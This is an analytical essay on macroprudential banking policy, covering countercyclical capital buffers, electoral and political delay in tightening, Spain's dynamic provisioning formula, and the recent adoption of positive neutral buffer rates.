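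This evidence also weakens the case for using the buffer to smooth the cycle. If banks can build it in a boom without lending less, requiring it will not restrain the boom, however quickly officials act. Anyone who defends early buffers because they cost little therefore cannot also expect them to do much to control credit.

The defence also doesn't help when a shock arrives before the capital has been built up. Some shocks come without any warning in the credit data, and others come while officials are still waiting for a warning. At the end of 2019, just before the pandemic, countercyclical buffers in the European Union averaged only 0.3% of risk-weighted assets, so authorities that released them in 2020 freed little capital (ECB/ESRB, *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle*, 2025). Several European countries have since begun to require the buffer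 before they see signs of excessive credit, partly because they expect to recognise the next danger late.

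## Political pressure, delay and regulatory capture

Officials may recognise a boom in time and still do nothing. From the mid-1990s, Dutch mortgage debt grew until it exceeded annual GDP, and policymakers could see that this was risky. Klaas Knot, then president of the Dutch central bank, describes what happened in the opening of Houben, Nijskens and Teunissen's *Putting Macroprudential Policy to Work*, which the bank published after a seminar in 2014. The government kept the tax relief that encouraged people to borrow. When the central bank suggested capping mortgages relative to property values, it met fierce resistance from people who thought the state should not interfere in private contracts. It also did not push hard for a cap, because it believed its microprudential mandate did not cover risks in the housing market. The banks proposed limiting interest-only mortgages, but the competition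 authority refused because this would restrict consumers' choice.

After 2008, Dutch house prices fell by more than 20%, and 30% of mortgages exceeded the value of the home. More than a million households cut their spending to repair their finances, which deepened the downturn. Knot said that nobody took action even though everybody cared.

### Four reasons for delay

At least four mechanisms can stop officials from tightening, though critics tend to blame such failures on politics. A remedy for one mechanism may do nothing about another.

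Inaction bias is the tendency to delay tightening because its drawbacks are immediate, while its benefits come later and go unseen. A family refused a mortgage knows it at once, but nobody can identify the people who kept their homes because tightening prevented a crisis. Houben and colleagues add that officials want more evidence for acting than for waiting, and that people underestimate the risk of disasters they have not seen for a long time. In April 2008, the Irish authorities were still describing the country's banks as healthy.

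Time inconsistency can lead officials to delay even when they weigh costs and benefits correctly. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the general problem in 1977. Suppose an authority promises to raise capital requirements in two years. If banks believe it, they start lending more cautiously now, which prevents £5 billion of expected losses. The increase itself will cost the economy £2 billion and prevent another £1 billion of losses, so the plan is worth £4 billion overall. But after two years of cautious lending, the £5 billion of losses has already been prevented. Going ahead would then cost £1 billion more than it saves, so the authority does better by breaking its promise. Banks can foresee this, so they never become cautious and the authority gains nothing.

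Electoral pressure comes from politicians who want credit to be easy when people vote. Research on American presidential elections found that voters punished the governing party's candidates for credit crunches but did not reward them for mortgage booms.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Suppose a weaker rule is worth £1 billion a year to five large banks and costs the public £1.4 billion a year in expected crisis losses. Each bank gains £200 million a year on average, which can pay for a great deal of lobbying. The public's loss is £50 a year for each of 28 million households, and few people will write to their member of parliament over that amount.

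| Mechanism | Who gains from delay | Who decides | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction bias | Officials, who avoid a row | Any authority with discretion | Delay in every boom, whether or not an election is near |
| Time inconsistency | The public in the short run, but not over time | An authority free to go back on its word | Plans to tighten that lapse when the time comes |
| Electoral pressure | Politicians in office | Ministers, or officials close to them | Less tightening before elections, especially of rules that voters notice |
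| Regulatory capture | Banks | Supervisors close to the industry | Weak rules on banks at all times |

Salter's complaint about regulators' incentives applies even to honest officials. An official who tightens in a boom is certain to annoy people, while one who waits may have left the job before the crisis comes, and can say that hardly anyone expected it.

### Elections and mortgage rules

Electoral pressure is the easiest of the four to test, because election dates are public and many are fixed years ahead. Müller's *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation* (2023) covers 221 elections in 58 countries from 2000 to 2014 and finds that rules on mortgages and consumer credit were looser before elections, particularly when the economy was growing.

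Müller's 2019 working paper of the same title details the method. Müller records whether each country tightened or loosened its rules in each quarter, then compares the quarter before an election with other quarters. The comparison controls for lasting differences between countries, worldwide events, and 18 measures of the state of the economy and the banks. The strictest version compares only quarters in the same country and year.

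The main measure is an index that rises when a country tightens capital requirements for particular kinds of lending, mostly mortgages and consumer loans, and falls when it loosens them. The index rose by an average of 0.011 a quarter. In the quarter before an election, the change was 0.029 lower with all the economic measures included and 0.041 lower in the strictest version, enough to turn a slight average tightening into a slight loosening. Only about one quarter in 16 came just before an election, so elections explain well under 1% of the variance in the index. Müller says that the 0.041 effect accounts for more than 20% of the variation in these requirements, but that figure is too high because it comes from comparing the effect with the standard deviation of the index.

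The pattern arises mainly because authorities held back from tightening, not because they loosened. No country in the sample tightened these capital requirements in the quarter before an election. But the sample contains only 51 changes to them, so one would expect only about three in those quarters even if elections made no difference. To check whether luck could explain the result, Müller invented 1,000 sets of election dates, and fewer than 1% of them produced an equally strong pattern.

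Countries were also less likely to tighten caps on mortgages relative to property values as an election approached. Müller found little sign of an electoral cycle in general capital requirements, which apply to all of a bank's lending. The countercyclical capital buffer is a requirement of this kind, so the study gives little reason to think elections keep it low. Borrower limits, which can take effect sooner than the buffer and have a better record, seem more exposed to electoral pressure.

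Other details also suggest that politicians contributed to the delay. The effect was about ten times as large before close elections as before one-sided ones. It was more than twice its usual size when credit was growing unusually fast, which is when authorities are supposed to tighten macroprudential policy. Authorities did not clearly make up for the delay after the vote, although the evidence on this is weaker.

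Müller also looked for signs of capture. The electoral cycle was no stronger where a few banks dominated the market, where former politicians sat on banks' boards, or where the central bank's governor had worked in finance. This makes it unlikely that banks caused the electoral timing, but it does not rule out capture in general. Banks can lobby in any year, and a regulator that always gave them what they wanted would show no electoral cycle.

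The most awkward finding for supporters of macroprudential policy is that, in countries where the central bank took the macroprudential decisions, greater central bank independence did little to weaken the electoral cycle in macroprudential policy, though it did weaken the one in interest rates. Müller also reports this contrast in an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. In the abstract of the 2023 version, Müller no longer mentions the contrast and instead stresses that the cycle is stronger where institutions are poor and regulators have close ties to politicians. Müller had already found in the working paper that the cycle was stronger in countries whose central bank governor once worked at the finance ministry.

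Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025) reproduced Müller's results from the original data. The main results held when they measured policy changes differently and varied the statistical methods, but the electoral cycle disappeared when they used newer data covering a longer period. They suggest that the original results depend on rather few policy changes, which fits the small numbers above. The original finding may have been partly chance, or the cycle may have faded as more countries set up macroprudential authorities after the financial crisis. Either way, Müller's study is much better evidence about the years before 2015 than about what authorities do now.

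Politicians also have other ways to make credit easier before a vote. *Political Credit Cycles*, which covers 165 countries from 1960 to 2013, finds that government and private credit rise significantly in election years, possibly because governments subsidise interest rates or give tax breaks for debt. Before Ireland's 2007 election, at the height of the housing boom, the government promised to cut the tax that first-time buyers paid on a house. If a regulator had capped mortgages that spring, it would have been restricting home buying while the government was promising to encourage it.

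### Why interest rates are easier to defend

Voters in many countries accept that unelected officials set interest rates. Danielsson and Macrae, in *The Fatal Flaw in Macroprudential Policy*, doubt that macroprudential officials can count on the same acceptance. A central bank has to measure only inflation, and its tools have powerful effects across the whole economy. Decades of research support its methods, and people still remember the 1980s. Macroprudential officials have no agreed definition of the problem or the objective, and their indicators are often imprecise and conflicting. Their decisions also tend to create identifiable winners and losers, which invites lobbying.

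Households excluded by a mortgage cap are easier to identify than those affected by a rise in interest rates. If a cap requires buyers of a £300,000 house to put down £60,000, a household with £40,000 cannot buy it. Another household with the same income and savings can, if their parents give them £20,000. A rise in interest rates would make the mortgage more expensive for both households, but the cap excludes only the first, and television reporters can easily find and feature that household.

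Danielsson and Macrae expect macroprudential policy to lose out to other goals except in an obvious emergency. They cite Sebastian Mallaby, who writes in his book on Alan Greenspan that the Federal Reserve knew about the risk from subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records) but was largely unable to act because Congress wanted more Americans to own homes.

Politics can also cause financial crises. During the 2016 referendum campaign, the Bank of England warned that leaving the European Union would have serious economic consequences. This put it on the losing side of a bitter argument, and politicians repeatedly attacked it afterwards. Officials who warn about political risks may therefore lose their reputation for impartiality, while those who keep quiet ignore a major cause of crises. Danielsson and Macrae see no good solution to this dilemma.

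Müller's contrast between interest rates and mortgage rules supports the first part of their argument, at least for the years before 2015. The argument is weaker when applied to general capital requirements, because borrowers rarely know that a bank refused them a loan to meet one. Banks do notice what they lose, so pressure on a capital buffer is more likely to result from regulatory capture than from an approaching election.

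### Britain loosens its limits

Britain recently relaxed both kinds of rule while its government was asking for growth and wider home ownership. In 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave lenders more freedom to offer mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) includes a letter of 28 October 2026 from the chancellor, John Healey, welcoming that decision. Healey wrote that the committee "should target improving access to home ownership without prejudicing financial stability" and should consider how its limit on such mortgages could help.

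High loan-to-income mortgages were already becoming more common. They made up 46% of new mortgage lending in the second quarter of 2026, up from 41.4% a year earlier (Loc, 2026). The looser limit would be expected to raise this share, although house prices, wages and interest rates affect it too. The rise will let some people buy a home who otherwise could not, but it leaves more households exposed if their incomes fall.

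The letter also urged the committee to finish its review of bank capital and to deal with overlapping requirements on lending within Britain. The committee completed the review on 26 November and proposed its half-point cut in major banks' requirements. Al Bayan's *بنك إنجلترا يخفض متطلبات رأس المال للمصارف* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, put the further reduction at about 0.3 points and said the Bank had warned of the risks of easing too far. According to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026), the Bank estimated that its wider reforms could allow banks to lend another £175 billion. Morningstar noted that banks could also spend the freed capital on dividends or share buybacks.

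The official case rests partly on the committee's legal duties. It must first protect financial stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy. The law also does not authorise it to act in ways it thinks would seriously damage the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth. The Bank judges that British banks have been resilient. Part of the plan is to lower the minimum requirements on domestic lending because the countercyclical buffer already provides protection there. If two requirements cover the same risk, removing one need not leave banks too weak.

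A sceptic would point out that the committee was proposing lower requirements at the government's urging while danger was growing, and that nobody was claiming a slump had begun. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on the same day as the proposals, warned of a greater risk that several weaknesses in the financial system would cause trouble at once. Norman (2026), in *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning*, had described the same combination of looser rules and warnings about risk in July, when the Bank set out its plans for broad reform.

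The letter does not prove that the chancellor got the committee to change its mind. It refers to overlaps that the review had already identified, so ministers may have been endorsing the committee's work rather than directing it. But a committee that knows what its government wants can act on it without being told to. Lower capital requirements are consistent with both capture and an honest finding that the old requirements overlapped. A better test will come when the evidence favours raising requirements but the government wants more lending, which higher requirements would reduce.

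### Do the safeguards work?

Houben and colleagues want institutions to have a "bias for action", starting with one authority that has a clear duty to protect the financial system and the tools to do it. The Dutch central bank's experience supports this, since it held back partly because it thought the problem was not its job. Houben and colleagues also want central banks to take the lead because they are independent of political pressure, but Müller's evidence casts doubt on that reason.

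The same study has more encouraging findings on financial stability committees, which bring together several regulators and sometimes the government. About half of the countries had one. The electoral cycle disappeared where the committee could implement its own decisions, but not where it could only give advice. One possible reason is that a government represented on the committee is less likely to undo a mortgage cap through the tax system. But countries that create powerful committees may differ in other ways, and if the cycle is absent from newer data, nobody can use those data to show that committees remove it.

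Individual decisions do not consistently show technicians acting boldly and politicians holding back. Britain's committee announced a higher buffer shortly before the 2016 referendum, and the Swiss government acted early, against its supervisor's advice.

Another safeguard is to make officials explain themselves when they don't act. Houben and colleagues call for "constrained discretion", in which officials use their judgement but start from clear principles and from indicators with thresholds. The burden of proof then falls on officials who ignore a warning. When Houben and colleagues proposed this in 2014, most macroprudential authorities were too new to have a track record. The requirement also works only as well as the indicators do. The American credit-to-GDP gap stayed far below zero for years after the 2008 crisis, so officials there could have justified inaction by citing it. Some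 critics would go further and bind officials with fixed rules.

Outside warnings have a poor record. Before the 2008 crisis, financial stability reports described excessive credit growth and investors' appetite for risk, but authorities did little about either. Outsiders can also make the same mistakes as insiders. In 2006, the International Monetary Fund, which reviews its member countries' economies, thought Ireland's financial system was well placed to withstand a fall in house prices. Adding more overseers may even delay action. Houben and colleagues counted five layers of decision-making in Europe and thought this complexity worsened the bias toward inaction.

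All of these safeguards give more weight to unelected officials. Whether a household with a £40,000 deposit should be able to buy a £300,000 house is partly a question of fairness, and voters may reasonably want a say in it. Danielsson and Macrae point out that if officials protect financial stability by visibly counteracting a government's policies, people may accuse them of frustrating democratic decisions. This objection is stronger for mortgage limits than for bank capital, where the public's main interest is in not paying for a rescue.

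Britain compromises by letting ministers state their wishes in a published letter while leaving the decision to the committee. Healey's letter went to the chairs of three parliamentary committees, who can ask the Bank whether it gave in. They can also ask how many people its mortgage limit has kept from buying a home, which the Bank can estimate much more easily than the number of crises the limit has prevented.

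## Fixed rules and why they misfire

If officials put off tightening because it is unpopular, a formula published in advance can raise banks' capital requirements in a boom without anyone having to propose the increase. In *Dynamic provisioning* (2012), Fernández de Lis and Garcia-Herrero, economists at the Spanish bank BBVA, argue that rules are better than discretion when officials' commitments would otherwise lack credibility. Banks also find a known formula easier to plan for. If it points to a higher requirement next year, they can start retaining profits now.

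A fixed rule keeps operating even in circumstances its designers did not foresee. Critics of macroprudential policy say any rule simple enough to fix in advance will be too crude for the job.

### Why a simple rule may be better

In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England argue that bank regulators need simple rules but have been writing complex ones. Their example of a simple rule is how a dog catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running at a speed that keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long and sorted loans into five risk classes, while the third was 616 pages long. By then a large bank's risk models could contain several million estimated numbers, many based on data that covered less than one full cycle of boom and crisis.

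A model with many parameters and little data tends to fit accidents of the past rather than lasting patterns. Haldane and Madouros demonstrated this by generating artificial share prices from a process they had chosen, then using several models to forecast how much the prices would fluctuate. With less than about two years of daily data, a simple model forecast better than the one that matched the true process. The true model needed some 400 years of data to pull ahead.

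Haldane and Madouros also tested two measures of capital on about 100 of the world's largest banks. The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total assets, while the risk-weighted ratio divides it by its risk-weighted assets. If Danielsson's bank, with its £100 loans to a hot-dog stand and to Apple, has £18 of capital, its leverage ratio is 9% (£18 out of £200) and its risk-weighted ratio is 6% (£18 out of £300). Of the banks tested, 37 failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', but their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different.

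Among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, by contrast, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio. These banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, so some may have met it while buying riskier assets. Or the risks of a small local bank may be easier to measure. Even so, when Haldane and Madouros estimated a model with five kinds of indicator from only 100 of these banks, it predicted failures among the others less well than a model that gave every bank the same chance of failing.

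These tests concern which banks will fail, not when a boom has gone too far, so they are good evidence for a simple requirement that applies all the time but weaker evidence for a formula that moves with the cycle. Haldane and Madouros wanted a shorter rulebook and fewer, more experienced supervisors with more room for judgement, rather than formulas in place of officials.

### The credit-to-GDP gap on autopilot

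The Basel Committee's guide, which converts the credit-to-GDP gap into a suggested buffer, is about as simple as a formula for the cycle can be. Repullo and Saurina (2011), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, asked what would happen if authorities followed it mechanically. They calculated the gap for seven large economies from 1986 to 2009 and compared it with economic growth. If the formula raised requirements in good times and lowered them in bad ones, the gap and growth would move together. In six of the seven countries they moved in opposite directions, though in some the relationship was weak. The growth of credit itself, after inflation, did much better:

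| Country | Correlation of GDP growth with the credit-to-GDP gap | Correlation of GDP growth with credit growth |
|---|---|---|
| France | −0.42 | 0.62 |
| Germany | −0.06 | 0.32 |
| Italy | −0.22 | 0.30 |
| Japan | −0.19 | 0.61 |
| Spain | −0.29 | 0.67 |
| United Kingdom | −0.58 | 0.62 |
| United States | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Credit usually lags behind the economy. In a downturn, firms draw on existing credit lines while GDP stagnates or shrinks, so the ratio of credit to GDP stays high and takes time to fall back to its trend. In 2009, in the middle of a severe recession, the British ratio was 29.9 percentage points above its trend. The guide doesn't begin to reduce the buffer until this gap falls below 10 points, so a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have had to keep the full £2.5 billion of extra capital when it most needed to use it. Repullo and Saurina concluded that the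 gap violates the medical principle "First, do no harm."

The individual correlations are fragile. With a different measure of credit, the American correlation changes from 0.30 to −0.23. Repullo and Saurina also fitted a single, nearly straight trend to 24 annual figures, using a smoothing parameter that the Committee had chosen for quarterly data, so officials at the time would have calculated somewhat different gaps. But the British example doesn't depend on precise measurement.

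Defenders of the gap reply that nobody proposed using it this way. The Basel Committee said in 2009 that a strict rule would require certainty that its indicators would never give false signals, and that "this level of confidence will not be possible". Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis recommend the gap only for deciding when to build the buffer. To decide when to release it, they prefer signs of current distress, such as credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay). Drehmann and Tsatsaronis add that the negative correlation is weaker without the periods when authorities would have released the buffer.

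Growth may also be the wrong indicator. The buffer is for financial crises, and a recession can come in the middle of a lending boom. American growth was weak in 2001, but household debt kept rising until the crisis began in 2007. A rule tied to growth would have loosened requirements six years too early.

These replies make a fair case for using the gap to build the buffer. But they also concede that officials are still needed to run the buffer, and a fixed rule would have to work without them.

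Repullo and Saurina preferred another formula, which multiplies each bank's ordinary capital requirement by:

2 × N(α × (growth − average growth) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of growth, α sets the strength of the response, and N is the cumulative normal distribution, which keeps the multiplier between 0 and 2. The multiplier is 1 when growth is average. If α is 0.1 and growth is one standard deviation above average, the multiplier is 1.08, so a requirement of 10% rises to 10.8%. If growth is one standard deviation below average, the requirement falls to 9.2%.

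They were trying to solve a different problem from the Basel Committee's. Risk-weighted requirements rise automatically in a recession because loans become riskier. For loans to Spanish firms, Saurina and two colleagues estimated that the second Basel agreement would have required capital of 7.6% in the boom year of 2006 and 11.9% in the slump of 1993. The multiplier offsets this swing, but it would not react to a dangerous lending boom unless the economy was also growing fast. The Cleveland Fed's *Are the New Basel III Capital Buffers Countercyclical?* (2018) suggests that regulators could likewise consider a buffer that falls automatically in recessions.

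### Spain tries a formula

Spain had a countercyclical formula in force through a whole boom and bust. When it joined the euro, it gave up control of interest rates, and the European Central Bank's rates were too low for an economy where credit was growing by about 15% a year. In 2000 the Bank of Spain turned to banks' provisions, the money they set aside from profits to cover losses on loans.

Banks normally make a specific provision when a particular loan goes bad, so they set aside little in a boom and a great deal in a slump. The Spanish system, known as dynamic provisioning, added a general provision. From 2005 banks calculated it each year as:

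general provision = α × increase in loans + β × total loans − specific provisions

The first term charges banks for new lending. In the second, β reflects the average rate of specific provisions over the last credit cycle. Spain divided loans into six risk classes, each with its own α and β. For loans to small firms, α was 1.8% and β was 0.65%.

The formula tells a bank when to build up its general fund and when to draw on it, without anyone having to decide whether there is a boom. Suppose a bank's loans to small firms grow by €1 billion in a boom year and reach €10 billion, and it needs only €20 million of specific provisions. The formula gives €18 million plus €65 million minus €20 million, so the bank adds €63 million to the fund. A few years later, lending has stopped growing and bad loans require €200 million of specific provisions. The formula gives €65 million minus €200 million,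 so the bank takes €135 million out of the fund, and provisions reduce its profits by only €65 million.

Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012) studied the formula's effect on lending in *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*. Spain's credit register covers almost every business loan above €6,000, so they could compare loans to the same firm at the same time from banks that the formula affected differently. A change in the firm's prospects could not explain why one of its banks cut lending more than another.

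When the system began in 2000, banks that had to set aside more cut their lending more. But within three quarters the firms that borrowed from them had made up the difference, apparently by borrowing elsewhere, and their employment did not suffer. In a 2013 version of the study, the cuts were smaller for firms with little capital of their own, so the rule may have shifted some credit towards riskier borrowers.

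After the crisis began, firms could not switch banks so easily, because banks were almost 30% less likely to grant a loan to a new customer than in good times. According to the published version (2017), an extra percentage point of provisions at a firm's banks led to 9 points more credit for the firm, 6 points more employment and a 1 point better chance of survival. An extra point of provisions is a lot, since the whole general fund was only about 1.1% of the loans it covered. The study compares firms with each other, so it does not measure how much the system raised total lending. Two of its four authors worked for the Bank of Spain, which had designed the rule, but the comparison within each firm makes this unusually strong evidence that a buffer helps in a slump.

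The fund was far too small for the losses that followed. Trucharte and Saurina, in *Spanish Dynamic Provisions*, give the totals for Spanish banks, from which one can work out how much of the rise in specific provisions the fund absorbed:

| End of year | General fund (€ billion) | Specific provisions (€ billion) | Share of the rise since 2007 absorbed by the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 25.8 | 7.1 | – |
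| 2008 | 20.1 | 21.7 | 39% |
| 2009 | 10.4 | 38.6 | 49% |
| 2010 | 7.0 | 58.7 | 37% |
| 2012 | 3.3 | 120.4 | 20% |

For two years the fund did much of what its designers wanted. Then it ran down while the losses kept growing. It would have had to be more than four times as large to absorb the whole rise by 2012. Trucharte and Saurina estimate that the banks later rescued had built up €7 billion of general provisions, reducing the public money they needed by the same amount. *The 2008–14 banking crisis in Spain* puts the total cost of the crisis at around €80 billion, of which the state paid nearly three quarters.

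The formula did not stop the boom either. Credit growth slowed a little between 2001 and 2003, partly because of the dot-com bust, then climbed to nearly 25% in 2006. By then officials had loosened the rule. In 2004 provisions were worth nearly five times the value of bad loans, which looked excessive. Accounting bodies complained that the system smoothed profits and hid banks' true condition, and Spanish banks objected that their foreign competitors had no such burden. The 2005 revision lowered the ceiling on the fund, which some banks had already reached.

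The boom had produced the low level of bad loans that made the fund look excessive. Fernández de Lis and Garcia-Herrero conclude that the system was better at absorbing losses than at slowing the boom. They also observe that even rule-based systems tend to end up relying on officials' discretion, because the designers of a fixed formula would have to know the shape of the cycle in advance.

### Why inflation is easier to write a rule for

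Central bankers have had simple rules for interest rates for decades. The best known, by the economist John Taylor, takes the inflation rate, adds 2 percentage points, then adds half the amount by which inflation exceeds 2% and half the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. If inflation is 4% and output is at its sustainable level, the rule gives an interest rate of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7%.

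Agur and Sharma explain why nobody has written an equivalent rule for financial stability. Officials have no measure of systemic risk as clear as the inflation rate, as Danielsson and Macrae also point out, so they can't base a rule on a single number. The risk can build up in mortgages, business debt or funds that hardly existed before the last crisis, and each needs a different tool, whereas central banks control inflation mainly with one.

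The scarcity of crises makes this worse. A central bank collects 360 monthly inflation figures in thirty years. A rule that linked each of the Financial Policy Committee's 18 core indicators to five tools would need 90 coefficients, and the three British banking crises that Giese and colleagues counted are too few to estimate them. Officials could use one indicator and one tool instead, but that would bring back the problem with the credit-to-GDP gap, which was high in 2009.

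Agur and Sharma add that the uncertainty makes lobbying easier, because a bank facing a higher requirement can argue that the authority has measured risk wrongly.

Monetary policy has the same problem to a lesser degree. Nobody can observe the sustainable level of output either, and central banks use Taylor's rule only as a guide. But a central bank usually finds out within a year or two if it has misjudged inflation, while a macroprudential authority may not learn for twenty years that it set its buffer too low.

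### Just inside the line

Any rule with a threshold gives people a reason to move just across it. Spain's formula put mortgages below 80% of a property's value in its low-risk class and those above 80% in the next class up. Suppose a bank lends €162,000 against a flat worth €200,000, which is 81%. In the first year, α and β together add 1.94% of the loan, or about €3,140, to its general provision. If a friendly valuer puts the flat at €205,000, the loan drops to 79% and the charge to 0.71%, or €1,150, even though the risk is the same.

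Banks face the same temptation when rules sort assets into broad classes. According to a speech published by the BIS, the first Basel agreement had only a few risk classes, which seemed to push risk into whichever class had the lower weight. Regulators responded by letting banks calculate finer weights with their own models. Haldane and Madouros think this gave banks "near-limitless scope for arbitrage", because outsiders could no longer tell whether a low weight reflected a safe loan or a model that favoured the bank.

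The leverage ratio has no risk classes to exploit, but Goodhart's law still applies because a bank can take more risk without lowering the ratio. If Danielsson's bank moves its £100 from Apple to a second hot-dog stand, its leverage ratio stays at 9% while its risk-weighted assets double to £600, which halves its risk-weighted ratio to 3%. Haldane and Madouros therefore want regulators to give the two ratios more equal weight, so that a bank that games one is more likely to breach the other.

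The Basel guide for the countercyclical buffer is harder to game than mortgage caps or risk weights. The buffer rises gradually, so crossing the lower threshold from a credit-to-GDP gap of 2.0 to 2.1 adds only 0.03% of risk-weighted assets, and no single bank can do much to change a country's ratio of credit to GDP.

### Guided discretion

The Basel Committee settled on guided discretion, in which a published indicator informs officials, who make the final decision. Repullo and Saurina doubted that this would work in a downturn. They expected supervisors worried about bank failures to resist lowering capital requirements, and they thought lowering them might alarm investors. Even officials who cared about the whole system would probably do "too little too late".

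That prediction has not held up well. Britain's committee cut its buffer eight days after the 2016 referendum, Hong Kong cut its own in 2019 when the economy weakened, and several European authorities released theirs in 2020. Officials seem quite willing to use their discretion to loosen, and the gap is least useful for that decision.

It is less clear that a guide can make reluctant officials tighten. Houben and colleagues would make officials explain why they ignored a warning, but the Basel Committee's guidance gives them acceptable reasons: the credit-to-GDP gap can mislead, other indicators may conflict with it, and a fall in GDP can widen the gap without any new lending. A committee with 18 indicators can usually find one that supports waiting.

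The buffers that authorities have set show that they do not feel bound by the guide. Several European countries now require a buffer before credit looks excessive, when a mechanical reading of the gap would often give zero. This suggests that officials who want to act can do so despite the guide, but it doesn't show that the guide leads reluctant officials to act. Officials would also not always be right to follow the guide closely. Those in Brazil, for example, would have had good reason to ignore a decade-long signal that later estimates did not support, according to Quast's calculations.

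Spain's experience suggests that officials will loosen even a binding formula when a long boom makes it look unnecessary. But the Spanish authorities had to rewrite their rule in public to do so, while a committee with only a guide can keep policy loose by doing nothing. A country could gain this advantage of a rule without giving up judgement by letting the buffer rise with the guide unless officials vote to stop it. Delay would then lead to tightening. There would be more false alarms, because about 30% of the signals in Drehmann and Yetman's tests were wrong, and officials would have to be as willing to stop a mistaken increase as they have been to release a buffer in a slump.

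## Buffers that do not depend on reading the cycle

When the pandemic began, many authorities had little or no countercyclical buffer to release, and a growing number now require one even when nothing looks wrong. Some economists would go further and permanently require banks to hold several times as much capital, regardless of the cycle.

### What authorities could release in 2020

Buffers in the European Union averaged 0.3% of risk-weighted assets, so a full release would have freed only about €300 million for a typical bank with €100 billion of such assets. A few countries had larger buffers to release. According to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024), Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero in March 2020. Britain cut its buffer from 1% to zero, nine months before it was due to reach 2%. The Czech National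 Bank cut its buffer in steps, to 1% in March and 0.5% in June, because it expected banks' surplus capital to cover their losses and wanted to keep part of the buffer in case conditions worsened.

The Dutch central bank instead lowered a 3% buffer that applied to the country's three main banks, and promised to introduce a 2% countercyclical buffer once the crisis had subsided.

Sweden's financial supervisor thought that releasing its buffer in 2020 had helped, which was one reason it adopted a standing buffer a year later. But the supervisor was judging its own decision, and the effect of the release is hard to isolate because governments were also guaranteeing loans and paying wages. The Spanish loan data that Jiménez and colleagues studied are better evidence that spare capital supports lending in a slump, though they concern provisions after 2008.

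Releasing a buffer is meant to overcome banks' reluctance to dip into one that is still in force. But a bank may not be able to use all the released capital, because the same capital can count towards several requirements. Suppose a bank has £12 billion of capital and £8 billion of debt that the authorities could write off if it failed. Its capital requirement is £12 billion, including a £2 billion buffer. A separate rule, meant to ensure that a failing bank can be wound up without public money, requires £19 billion of capital and such debt combined. If the authority releases the buffer, the bank could lose £2 billion and still meet its capital requirement, but any loss above £1 billion would breach the second rule. A&O Shearman's *ECB and ESRB joint report on buffer usability* (2026), a law firm's summary of official work on this problem, warns that such overlaps could also limit authorities'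 ability to give banks more room in a crisis.

### A buffer for ordinary times

By November 2024, the Basel Committee counted at least 17 jurisdictions that had adopted a positive neutral rate, the buffer for normal times, or were in the process of doing so:

| Target rate | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| 2% | Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| 1.5% | Ireland |
| 1% | Australia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Hong Kong, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, South Africa, Spain |
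| 0.5% | Greece |

The last of these targets, those of Poland, Spain and Greece, were due to take effect in September and October 2026. The Committee's list covers its own members and the EU. The ESRB (2025), using a broader definition that includes other forms of early activation, counted 17 countries in the European Economic Area alone. EU authorities on average tightened their macroprudential stance in 2025, according to Newsquawk's *European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) Annual report*.

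Authorities give similar reasons for the change. They want capital they can release after any large shock, including a pandemic or a war. They also want to start early because they may underestimate the danger, and because building a buffer gradually out of profits costs banks less. The Netherlands and Sweden each planned two steps of 1% over two years.

Some laws were an obstacle because they allowed a buffer only when credit was growing too fast. Hong Kong changed its law in 2023 to remove that condition. The ESRB suggests that EU law should give less prominence to the credit-to-GDP gap, the indicator that the buffer was built around.

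A neutral rate does not always mean more capital. Most European countries expect it to build the buffer earlier without raising its peak, so a country that would have required 2.5% late in a boom would still require 2.5% then. When Britain decided in 2019 to double its neutral rate to 2%, it planned to lower other requirements so that banks' total capacity to absorb losses stayed about the same but the authority could release more of it. Most countries have not lowered other requirements in this way.

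### How officials choose the rate

Some authorities start from past losses when setting the buffer rate. For each bank, the Dutch central bank found the period between 2007 and 2016 with the largest total loss, counting any profitable quarters within it. These losses came to €12 billion, and the central bank set the rate in proportion to them. Other authorities run stress tests, which estimate how much capital banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. Officials then adjust the result by judgement.

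*Informing the positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer using stress test data* (Caccavaio, Cascini and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods the European Central Bank has developed for setting this buffer in the euro area. The first identifies bank losses that the domestic credit cycle and other known risks don't explain. A buffer of 1.1% would cover all but the worst quarter of outcomes, and 1.8% would cover all but the worst tenth. The second estimates how far a shock reduces GDP when risk is at its median level, and suggests a buffer of 1.3%. The third uses past European stress tests to estimate how much capital banks lose when unemployment rises or house prices fall. Applying those estimates to a moderately bad recession gives a similar answer.

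The agreement is less reassuring because the 1.3% figure assumes that a shock at the most dangerous point of the cycle requires a 2.5% buffer. A median shock does roughly half as much damage, so the method assigns it roughly half the buffer. If the most dangerous point required 5% instead, the same reasoning would give about 2.6%.

The stress-test method is sensitive to the choice of recession. Adding one percentage point to unemployment raises the suggested buffer rate by about 0.3 points. Taking a point off GDP growth adds 0.2, and taking a point off house prices adds 0.1. If these effects add up, a recession with unemployment one point higher, GDP growth one point lower and house prices three points lower would raise the rate by about 0.8 points, which could turn a 1% buffer into one of nearly 2%.

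Caccavaio and colleagues also caution that their method leaves out how banks affect each other. The forced sales that originally justified macroprudential policy are missing from the calculation, which suggests that its answer may be too low.

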